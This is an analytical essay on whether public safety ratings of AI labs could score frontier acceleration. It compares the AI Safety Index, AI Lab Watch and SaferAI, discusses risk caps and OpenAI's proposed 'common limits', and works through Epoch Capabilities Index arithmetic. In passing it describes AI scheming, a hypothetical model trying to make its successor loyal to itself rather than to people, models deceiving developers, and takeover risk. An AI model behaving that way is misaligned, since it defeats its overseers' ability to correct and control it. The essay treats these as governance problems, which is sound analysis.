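# Whether a public rating of AI labs could penalize frontier acceleration without perverse incentives

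## What lab ratings score now and what counting acceleration would add

A public rating of AI labs is a scorecard on which an outside organization grades the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The raters have no authority over those companies, so they rely on the grades to affect the companies' reputations. So far they have mostly graded safety practices, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, what it tells the public, and who inside the company can stop a launch. In a practice-based rating like this, raters take it for granted that the company is building advanced AI and judge how carefully it does so. An impact-oriented rating would more broadly assess how the company's existence and conduct change the overall risk from AI, including how much sooner dangerous capabilities arrive because of the company.

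Reviewers for the broadest current rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), gave their highest grade to Anthropic. In the evidence they prepared for those reviewers, the institute's staff wrote that Anthropic had arguably become the "leading driver of the superintelligence race", meaning the race to build AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The index scores labs' practices but not their speed, so both judgments can be right.

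### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI, published the fourth edition of its rating in July 2026. Its staff start from 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is a single thing to check about a company, such as whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy. Risk assessment (six indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities and the access that outside testers get before a release. Current harms (nine) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military work. Safety frameworks (four) covers companies' policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Existential safety (four) covers plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and accountability (four) covers legal structure and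 whistleblowers. Information sharing (ten) covers topics from technical disclosure to lobbying.

Staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports, and added survey answers from five of the nine companies. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance scholar Robert Trager, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. A written scale describes what an A or a D means in each domain, and the standard is absolute, so all nine companies could fail.

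Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within its domain, so one who thinks a company's legal structure matters more than its whistleblowing policy can grade accordingly. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the US university scale (an A is 4.0, an F is 0), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averages the six domains to get the overall score. Domains count equally however many indicators they have. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the ten in information sharing would be worth 1/60 of the overall score, and each of the four in existential safety would be worth 1/24.

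| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
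| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

### Where speed already touches the grades

Capability helps decide which companies get graded. The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies in its index by consulting Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, as it stood on April 11, 2026, and by considering continued investment and regional balance. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. Leaderboard rank doesn't affect a company's grade. A company that slowed down enough might eventually drop out of the index without ever having received credit for slowing.

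One of the 37 indicators directly concerns restraint at the frontier. It records whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, the institute's own open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Six current staff members at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind had signed, but nobody in the leadership of those companies had. The only chief executive to sign was Peng Zhang of Z.ai. His signature brought the company little visible benefit, since Z.ai got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, where nobody had signed. The indicator is also a weak proxy for pace, because Z.ai can support a ban that would bind everyone while it continues to build frontier models.

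Ratings come closer to scoring acceleration when they assess companies' promises to pause. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Its 2026 policy drops that unilateral promise and makes any delay depend partly on whether the company believes it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind first said in its framework that it would put development on hold if it could not manage a risk, then said that it might, and the current version contains no such commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its highest danger threshold with one to develop with mitigations. Reviewers counted these retreats, and a similar one at OpenAI, against the companies. But a pause pledge applies only at a danger threshold, so a company could push the frontier as fast as possible below that threshold without breaking its pledge or losing marks.

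One would expect speed to count in the existential safety domain, but the scoring does not explicitly address it. One indicator counts publications on safety research relevant to extreme risks (46 for Anthropic since 2023, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI), and capabilities research neither raises nor lowers that count. The written scale does reserve an F for a company that has no credible strategy and "lacks safeguards or increases catastrophic-risk exposure". Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. A reviewer could have read the scale as grounds for failing both. Yet the two companies received the best grades in the domain, a D+ each, for their research record and their support for outside researchers. The institute keeps individual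 grades confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether any reviewer lowered a grade because of the racing.

If acceleration were scored as a 38th indicator, the effect would be unpredictable because reviewers choose their own weights. The effect of adding it as a seventh domain can be calculated. If it counted as much as each of the other six, and reviewers gave the three leaders an F and everyone else an A, Anthropic would fall from 2.66 to 2.28 and Meta would rise from 1.32 to 1.70. All nine companies would keep their ranks, though Google DeepMind, at 1.72, would only just stay ahead of Meta. If the new domain had double weight, Meta would overtake OpenAI and Google DeepMind and nearly tie with Anthropic for first without changing any of its safety practices.

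Two narrower ratings also leave out speed. AI Lab Watch (2025), a site run by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored seven companies in July 2025 on seven categories of safety practice. It gave the most weight to risk assessment (27% of the total) and the prevention of scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them (21%). Anthropic scored highest with 27%, followed by Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%. Acceleration comes up only in a category worth 8%, where half a sentence adds that companies should "not share some capabilities research", though they should share information on incidents, risks and capabilities. This discourages companies from helping rivals by publishing methods, but a company that kept its methods secret and pulled ahead would fully satisfy it. The scores also call for some caution, since Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted in *New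 scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* to not feeling great about the numbers and to seeing the site mostly as a collection of information.

The nonprofit SaferAI reads only the companies' published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve of them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. The paper argues that a framework should commit the company to pausing development or deployment if it cannot put the required safeguards in place, which again would slow a company only at a danger threshold. Meta scores one point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch put it 16 points below. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since they credit explicit commitments and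 the other raters also count things like research output. Even raters who agree on grading practices can score a company very differently depending on what they count.

### What a penalty for speed would be a penalty for

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. Acceleration means making a level of capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. Nobody can observe acceleration directly, because nobody can observe when the capability would otherwise have arrived. A rater who wanted to penalize acceleration would have to grade something visible instead, and there are three candidates.

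A company's frontier contribution is the amount by which its model exceeds the best earlier model from any developer on a stated measure. If the best model so far scores 150 on an index of ability and a new one scores 156, the new model's contribution is six points. A model that scores 149 contributes nothing, even if it is impressive or its makers tested it carelessly. Measuring this contribution accurately is a separate difficulty.

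Release pace is how often a company releases new models to the public and how soon after finishing them. It is meant to capture the pressure on rivals, who tend to respond with releases of their own, and the time outsiders have to find problems before the next model arrives. A company can score very differently on release pace and on contribution. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on an unprecedented scale. According to the Future of Life Institute, the public didn't get a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, until June. Anthropic would score badly on contribution for those months but rather well on release pace.

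The remaining candidate is what companies say about racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Such statements are supposed to reveal what a company intends. They may also add to the race, since a chief executive who promises investors to reach AGI first gives every competitor a reason to hurry. They are hard to score because the same statement can be both racing talk and a warning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is 90–95% certain that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years, and puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 25%. A rater looking for racing talk might count the forecast against Anthropic, but the Future of Life Institute has an indicator that favors frank talk about extreme risks, and its staff list Anthropic's leaders among the most consistent communicators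 of them. Arthur Mensch of Mistral says he does not believe in AGI and has called the rhetoric around it an attempt at "creating God". He would easily pass a test for racing talk, yet his company came last in the index, where reviewers faulted its leadership for dismissing frontier risk.

None of the three candidates is the same as acceleration, which depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the company had acted differently or had not existed. If a rival was one month from finishing an equally strong model, the first company brought that capability forward by a month, no matter how large its frontier contribution looks. If the rival was working that fast only because the first company existed, then the first company brought the capability forward by more than a month.

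A penalty can also be a perverse incentive, which is a reward or penalty that leads the people it targets to make the original problem worse. For example, an office manager who wants computer faults fixed sooner might pay the help desk for every request it closes. If staff then close requests before fixing the faults, callers have to rejoin the back of the queue and faults last longer. A low grade for frequent releases could similarly backfire if companies responded by keeping their strongest models for internal use, where outsiders cannot test them.

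### How a grade reaches a company

All this matters only if companies care about their grades. Stelling and colleagues cite research in which companies often did respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affected hiring or dealings with regulators. A grade on speed would probably have the best chance of influencing companies through hiring. The 15 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the superintelligence statement are a tiny fraction of the workforce, but they show that some of the people who build frontier models want a limit on them.

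A business that builds on a lab's model can use a safety rating to see what operational or legal risks it might inherit, and an investor can use one to judge exposure. Both have reason to avoid a lab that scores badly on safety. But a bad mark for frontier contribution could attract them, because the lab that has pushed the frontier furthest is selling what they want to buy.

The index has received wide press coverage. The Future of Life Institute lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *Nature* among the outlets that covered its previous edition. Coverage tends to focus on the companies with low grades. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), for example, led with the poor marks of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. A grade for acceleration would more often embarrass the companies at the top of the index.

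Policymakers can already use ratings of safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish these frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, so a low score from SaferAI helps officials decide where to look for violations. Campaign groups can cite the same score when they press for stricter rules. A low grade on speed would be more likely to support the case for new laws than to help officials find violations of existing ones.

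Ratings can also work through comparison between companies, because a company can hardly call a practice impractical when a rival already follows it. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, against a median of 18%. A low-scoring company can therefore start copying its rivals immediately. On acceleration, it is less clear what the leading company would copy from those behind it, other than falling back to their position.

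There is little evidence that the grades have changed what companies do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, as saying that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He also noted that more than half the companies now answer it, up from little interest at first. But Tegmark is not a neutral source, and xAI, which had answered before, did not answer in 2026. Mistral responded to its last place by objecting that the method penalizes companies that let customers download and adapt their models. While the institute was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all loosened their promises to pause.

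## Three views on whether a grade should count acceleration

People who want ratings to make AI safer disagree about how to grade a company that tests its models carefully but also pushes the frontier harder than anyone else. Some would mark it down for its speed. Others would grade only how carefully it works. A third group would publish how fast each company is moving but grade the company on how much danger it creates. Few of them were writing about scorecards, so their views on grading mostly have to be inferred from what they think of the companies.

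### Counting acceleration against a company

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, one reader hoped that people would treat its scores as a measure of relative, not absolute, responsibility. The reader pointed out that a company could rank first and still pose a risk that reasonable people would call unacceptable.

The same caution applies to the Future of Life Institute's index, even though it grades companies against an absolute standard. An A would mean that a company does what reviewers expect of a careful developer, but the world could still be safer without that company.

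Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, made a harsher version of this point in 2023. Before that year's AI Safety Summit, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling." Soares thought most of the requests were fine but rejected the idea of responsible scaling. He argued that nobody could scale responsibly at the time, because any technical work that brought smarter-than-human AI closer carried an unacceptable risk. He still ranked six of the companies' policies, with Anthropic's first and OpenAI's second, but said he would give every company an F, some a much higher F than others.

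Soares also objected that the most conscientious companies scale up by default, unless some vaguely described danger stops them. He would have found the situation much less dire if they had promised not to scale up unless they really needed to, and had listed in advance what would count as a need.

Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the research program AI Safety Camp, has made a detailed case against Anthropic. The company's founders left OpenAI saying they would put safety first, and their supporters hoped they would set an example for the industry. Ellen wants people to judge Anthropic by that original justification for its existence, and thinks the company falls short. Ellen describes the founders as "moderate accelerationists" who sped up AI while giving safety reasons for doing so.

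Much of Ellen's evidence predates Anthropic. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. In January 2020 several of Anthropic's future founders published a paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Ellen complains that the paper drew competitors' attention to the idea of scaling faster. After GPT-3, researchers at Google and Meta pressed for similar resources, and their leaders agreed once ChatGPT had succeeded. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

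The founders and their allies defended scaling up by arguing that someone else would soon do it anyway, and that whoever got there first could make the models safe before releasing them. Some also argued that using the available chips early would prevent a more sudden jump later. Ellen replies that Google's executives were still holding back after GPT-3, and that OpenAI quickly turned GPT-3 into a commercial product. As for the chips, OpenAI's demand led Microsoft to build more data centers and Nvidia to make more chips.

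Anthropic began cautiously. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and initially kept it for safety research. In March 2023 it explained that it generally did not publish capabilities work because it did not want to speed up progress. A month later, journalists obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic described plans for a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day, which would require a billion dollars over 18 months.

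Ellen admits that this is not a balanced analysis, and some of it would be hard to use in a rating. Most of the acceleration Ellen describes happened at OpenAI. A rater who grades companies would have to count GPT-3 against OpenAI, even though some of the people responsible now run a competitor. Ellen also concedes that none of Anthropic's releases up to late 2024 was a major advance on what already existed. A rater who scored contributions to the frontier would have graded Anthropic leniently in those years and harshly in 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's staff called it arguably the leading driver of the race.

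AI Lab Watch rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad companies based on their activities, but another reader of the site thought their position in the industry was really bad for safety because they depend on AI for their revenue. Google DeepMind's employees hold stock in Alphabet, whose value at the time depended much more on other businesses. An impact-oriented rating could include this difference in incentives, which a list of safety practices leaves out.

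Nobody seems to have turned these arguments into a detailed scoring scheme. A scheme based on Soares's and Ellen's arguments might start by having each company publicly commit to the conditions under which it would build a model that moves the frontier, for example that a rival already had one as strong, or that a particular piece of safety research required it. The rater would then measure each new model's lead over the best earlier one and convert it into time. If the frontier had been rising by 1.5 points a month, a six-point lead would represent four months of progress. The rater would lower a company's grade a lot for an unexplained lead, but only a little for one that met its published conditions.

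The rater would count release pace only for models that advance the frontier, since a stream of small, cheap models puts less pressure on rivals. It would also count a lab's public statements that it aims to reach AGI first, but not forecasts or warnings. For example, Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not lower Anthropic's grade.

The rater would print this score next to the practice grade but keep it out of the average, because otherwise a company could overtake a more careful rival just by being slow. The best possible score would be "no contribution" rather than an A, so a company would get no praise for lagging behind. A company's entry might show a C+ for practices and, beside it, "four months, unexplained".

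Even this version would miss much of what bothers Ellen. The scaling-laws paper was not a model, and ChatGPT was more a popular product than a research breakthrough, yet both made other companies move faster. Like any score for frontier contribution, this version would also ignore how close a rival was.

### Grading practices only

Organizations that grade practices have mostly explained why they chose their criteria and said less about why they left out speed, but their explanations still make a good case for leaving it out. The Future of Life Institute worries that competition may reward profits over safety, so it publishes its index to make companies' safety practices visible and comparable. This can work only if outsiders can observe a practice and the company can change it.

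Stein-Perlman wanted criteria that anyone could evaluate objectively, with as few hidden judgment calls as possible, which meant leaving out some real considerations. For instance, Stein-Perlman suggested that a perfectly responsible lab might release a risky model because the benefit of alerting the public outweighed the danger, but noted that capturing every such nuance would make the scorecard less simple and clear. A rater who scored release pace would constantly have to make such judgments. Two honest raters could easily disagree, for example, about whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos did more to hurry its rivals or to warn everyone else about AI's hacking abilities.

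The Future of Life Institute also tells companies how to get a better practice grade, listing improvements that each could make with "relatively modest effort". OpenAI could remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and could assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely. Google DeepMind could establish which internal body can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta could strengthen its protection of whistleblowers. The companies could make all these changes and still build the same models. Positions in the index have also changed, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh.

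A mark for frontier contribution would give the leading company no such list, only a reason to leave the frontier.

Amodei's "race to the top" argument gives Anthropic's leaders a particular reason to think that this would be a loss. When a company at the frontier makes a costly safety commitment, such as a promise not to release models above a certain level of capability until it has strong enough safeguards, its competitors come under pressure to make similar commitments, and governments may eventually write the shared practice into law. Amodei has said that he wants an industry "where everyone can be the good guy". The argument works best for a company at or near the frontier, since rivals have less reason to copy a company they have left behind. Penalizing Anthropic for being at the frontier would therefore penalize the position that is supposed to help it influence its competitors.

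Someone can accept much of this and still think speed is dangerous. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently become a trustee of Anthropic, supported companies' scaling policies in 2023 partly because a published policy gives outsiders something definite to judge and argue about. He also wrote that rapid development posed a very large risk, which even very good policies would not eliminate and a durable, enforced global pause would reduce further. He did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. On this view, a scorecard should improve companies' voluntary practices, and governments should deal with the pace of development.

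The race to the top has had mixed results. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute found that companies were publishing fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Legal requirements probably explain some of that improvement. Comparison between companies can also lower standards. Some companies weakened their pledges to pause by making them depend on what competitors do.

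Practices are also hard to observe. The Future of Life Institute relies heavily on what companies publish, yet it concluded that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their commercial conduct, which made their stated commitments an unreliable guide to their practices. Stein-Perlman agreed with a reader that Google's information security seemed better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but found it hard to capture the difference with objective criteria and public information.

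Some differences between companies are easy to check but hardly matter. Matthew Gray, who read the 2023 company policies more closely than Soares did, gave the example of two companies that reward people for reporting flaws. If one pays at most $15,000 and the other $20,000, the second isn't necessarily safer. Gray thought that a meaningful evaluation would have to look at companies' track records as well as their policies. A rater can look up a policy in an afternoon, but finding out whether the company follows it and whether it lowers the risk takes judgment and sometimes inside access. Grading practices therefore has an advantage over grading acceleration, but a smaller one than the raters' preference for objective criteria suggests.

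The people who award practice grades may be dissatisfied with what the grades leave out. Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, acknowledged that companies were doing good safety work but said "the capabilities race has become more extreme".

### Publishing the pace and limiting the risk

Faster AI development isn't always more dangerous. A company might advance quickly with a system it understands well, or slowly with one that is already deceiving it. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, bases its preferred policy on the distinction between speed and danger. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance.

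The group describes several options for the government. The simplest is a temporary pause. The government could also make companies reserve most of their computing power for outside customers and published safety research. Or it could stop them from using their newest models to do AI research, perhaps by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. All these rules limit speed, which the group calls an "imperfect proxy" for what it wants to reduce. Its best guess is that an ideal regime would set a maximum level of risk.

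Under that regime, several independent organizations would have the same access to a company as its employees do. Each would estimate the company's existential risk, the chance that its operations over a specific future period lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Each company's figure would be a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights used for every company. The government would require companies to keep their figures below a limit, such as 1% a month.

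The group gets to 1% from an example. Suppose that at full speed, AI would go from fully automating programming to outperforming top human experts at virtually every intellectual task in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Suppose also that the limits could bring the risk down to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China, and that there are three frontier companies. If each company runs a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk over those 54 company-months is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%.

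The answer depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the limits stretched it to three years, each company would have to keep its risk below roughly 0.5% a month to hold the total near 40%. Both figures are enormous by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

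Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself rather than to people. Slowing down would probably help, but the company mainly needs to withdraw the model until it has a good remedy, and a limit on risk directly rewards that. Such a limit also gives companies a reason to agree on AI designs that are safer but ten times less efficient. It lets a company move ahead when it has strong evidence of safety, which leaves more time to use capable AI for safety research. A fixed cap on research computing instead provides most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group thinks extra time is worth more later, when the systems are both more dangerous and more useful.

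The proposal assumes that the government enforces the limit, but it says companies could also adopt one voluntarily, which might lead to a race to the top without any explicit agreement. A public rating could use the same approach. The rater would publish each company's pace as information, counting unreleased models and using a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It would then report whether each company's estimated risk was above or below the limit, without ranking the companies. A company at the frontier could pass if it showed that its work was safe, and a company behind the frontier could fail if its practices were dangerous.

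In 2023, Soares similarly called for a panel of independent actuaries to estimate the risk from each major lab, separately from the value it offers, so that the public would not have to take the companies' word for it. In the purest version, each company would pay everyone it puts at risk a premium based on the estimate. Soares and the AI Futures Project agree on much of what an assessor should measure. They would probably disagree about the limit, because Soares thinks every step toward smarter-than-human AI is unacceptably risky and so would be unlikely to accept 1% a month.

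The AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks. The regime would work only with competent assessors, and existing outside assessments, such as one by the nonprofit evaluator METR, give no numerical estimate of risk. Companies would press the assessors to find their AI safe. A government could use the assessors' discretion to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a simple cap on computing power. The regime might also do too little for safety research that produces results only in the long run.

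The group also warns that an assessment of near-term risk can miss effects on others, such as a competitor stealing or copying a model. This gap is serious for anyone who worries about acceleration, because a company might build a much stronger model safely and still push its rivals into building unsafe ones. It would stay under its own limit while doing what Ellen objects to. To count that effect, assessors would have to estimate how rivals would respond, which would make their figures even less certain.

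Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose thresholds only for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. They also propose incentives to move people and computing power from that research into safety work and useful applications of AI. They argue that innovation as a whole need not slow down. They hope concrete thresholds will make compromise easier, since some of the disagreement about pacing comes from different predictions of how far AI can automate its own development. People who doubt that AI will ever cross a threshold lose little by agreeing to it.

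Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit that combines capability with safety. In September 2026, he argued that labs had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (Mink, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). He wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards. Days earlier, OpenAI had launched its Astra model with confident claims about the model's alignment.

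In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. He argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

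*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full the same post's proposal for "common limits". Developers would commit not to go beyond a certain level, based on loss and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other programs check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects today's main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models improve, just as new capabilities appear that may go untested. He hopes the first limit would lead to a series of them.

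Pachocki's limits would apply to every developer that signed up, unlike the pause pledges that companies have since loosened. A company could not excuse itself by pointing to a rival that had promised nothing, unless a frontier developer stayed out.

The first reactions suggest that publishing a measure of pace can create some pressure without a grade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR also hoped other companies would follow. OpenAI got credit for disclosing its progress, whereas a penalty for frontier contribution would have given it a reason not to disclose.

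The limits themselves drew more criticism. Loss figures from different companies are not directly comparable, and Davidmanheim pointed out that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this would be easy. Davidmanheim answered that a good-faith effort to agree on a common rule should not leave other companies to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

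Stein-Perlman, in a reply to the same post, objected to any limit on how capable a trained model may be, arguing that companies would keep discovering better methods while they waited, and that a country such as China could steal those methods and end the slowdown suddenly. Stein-Perlman also thinks that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If so, companies that wanted to continue would be tempted to choose an easy milestone. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that companies can use. Stein-Perlman, whose own scorecard grades practices, therefore also favors limiting pace, but not through a scorecard.

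### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable, which no measurement will settle. But much of it turns on factual questions:

- Can outsiders measure how far a company has moved the frontier, including with models that it has not released?
- How much later would the same capabilities have arrived without that company?
- If a careful leader slowed down, would the companies that caught up with it be less careful?
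- Would a low grade for speed lead companies to slow down, or to hide their models and watch their words?
- Can anyone reliably separate safety research from research that also makes models more capable?
- Do a leading company's safety practices reduce the total risk by more than its speed adds to it?
- Can independent assessors estimate a company's risk accurately enough, and resist enough pressure from the company, for a limit on risk to mean anything?

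## Measuring how much a lab has advanced the frontier

To score a company's frontier contribution, a rater needs a scale that covers every company's models, a release date for each model, and a margin of error for each score. Public data show roughly who led and when, but they are much less reliable for measuring the size of a lead, which matters most for a numerical penalty.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

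Researchers usually measure a model's ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark can't track progress for long because it can't separate models that all score near 0% or near 100%, and new models pass quickly through the range in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined about 40 benchmarks into one scale that covers around 200 models. The research group Epoch AI publishes an ongoing version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

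The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. Each model gets one number for its ability. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, and a slope that describes how sharply scores rise as ability increases. The three numbers predict how a model will do on a benchmark:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, a model two units above it 88%, and a model one unit below it 27%.

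Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model Y scores 88% on the same benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and model Z scores 73% on the hard one. Y is two units stronger than X on the easy benchmark, and Z is two units stronger than Y on the hard one. So Z is four units stronger than X, even though X and Z have no benchmark in common.

Real results don't fit together this neatly, and nobody knows the slopes in advance. A computer therefore searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that comes closest to reproducing the recorded scores. Epoch then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

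This takes little work, because it reuses existing test results, and it produces a plausible ranking. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies a model's abilities, that benchmarks rarely capture the complexity of real work, and that scores depend on how testers run the model. They also warn that developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks without improving it in general. A penalty would instead give developers a reason to score lower, and the statistics can't distinguish a weak model from a strong one that its developer has held back on every test. Google DeepMind funded the original research and some of its staff took part, so a rater who used the index to penalize companies would be relying on a method that one of those companies helped design.

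### When the frontier sped up

The index can show whether the frontier as a whole is moving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It judged each curve mainly by how well it predicted the six months after the data used to fit it.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the index itself, a combined score for mathematics, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

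The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. WeirdML is a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

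By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the frontier's rise at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months earlier. A rater trying to identify which company's release started the acceleration would get a different answer from each date.

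Future changes might be easier to catch. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, which is quick enough for a rating published once or twice a year. But they simulated a sudden change, and a real acceleration might be gradual. Detecting an acceleration also wouldn't show which companies had caused it.

### Dividing the rise among companies

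A simple formula for each company's part in the rise is:

frontier contribution = sum, over the company's releases in a period, of max(0, new score − best earlier score of any developer)

The "max" means that a model scoring below the record counts as zero, not as a negative number. According to the scores and dates Epoch AI published at the end of 2025, six releases raised the record that year. OpenAI's o1 had set the previous record, 142.28, in December 2024.

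| Release | Developer | Date in 2025 | Score | Best earlier score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | April 9 | 144.03 | 142.28 | 1.75 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 16 | 146.76 | 144.03 | 2.73 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 10 | 148.75 | 146.76 | 1.99 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7 | 150.00 | 148.75 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 7 | 150.33 | 150.00 | 0.33 |
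| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 18 | 153.99 | 150.33 | 3.66 |

OpenAI contributed 6.30 points over the year and Google DeepMind 5.41. Anthropic contributed nothing, although seven of its models from that year are in the data. The contributions add up to 11.71 points, exactly as much as the frontier rose, because the formula divides the rise among the companies. A company therefore can't reduce its total by splitting one big advance into several small releases, unless a rival sets a record in between.

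The ranking depends heavily on the period measured. From July to December, Google DeepMind contributed 3.66 points and OpenAI 1.58, so a half-yearly rating would have penalized Google DeepMind more, whereas an annual rating would have penalized OpenAI more.

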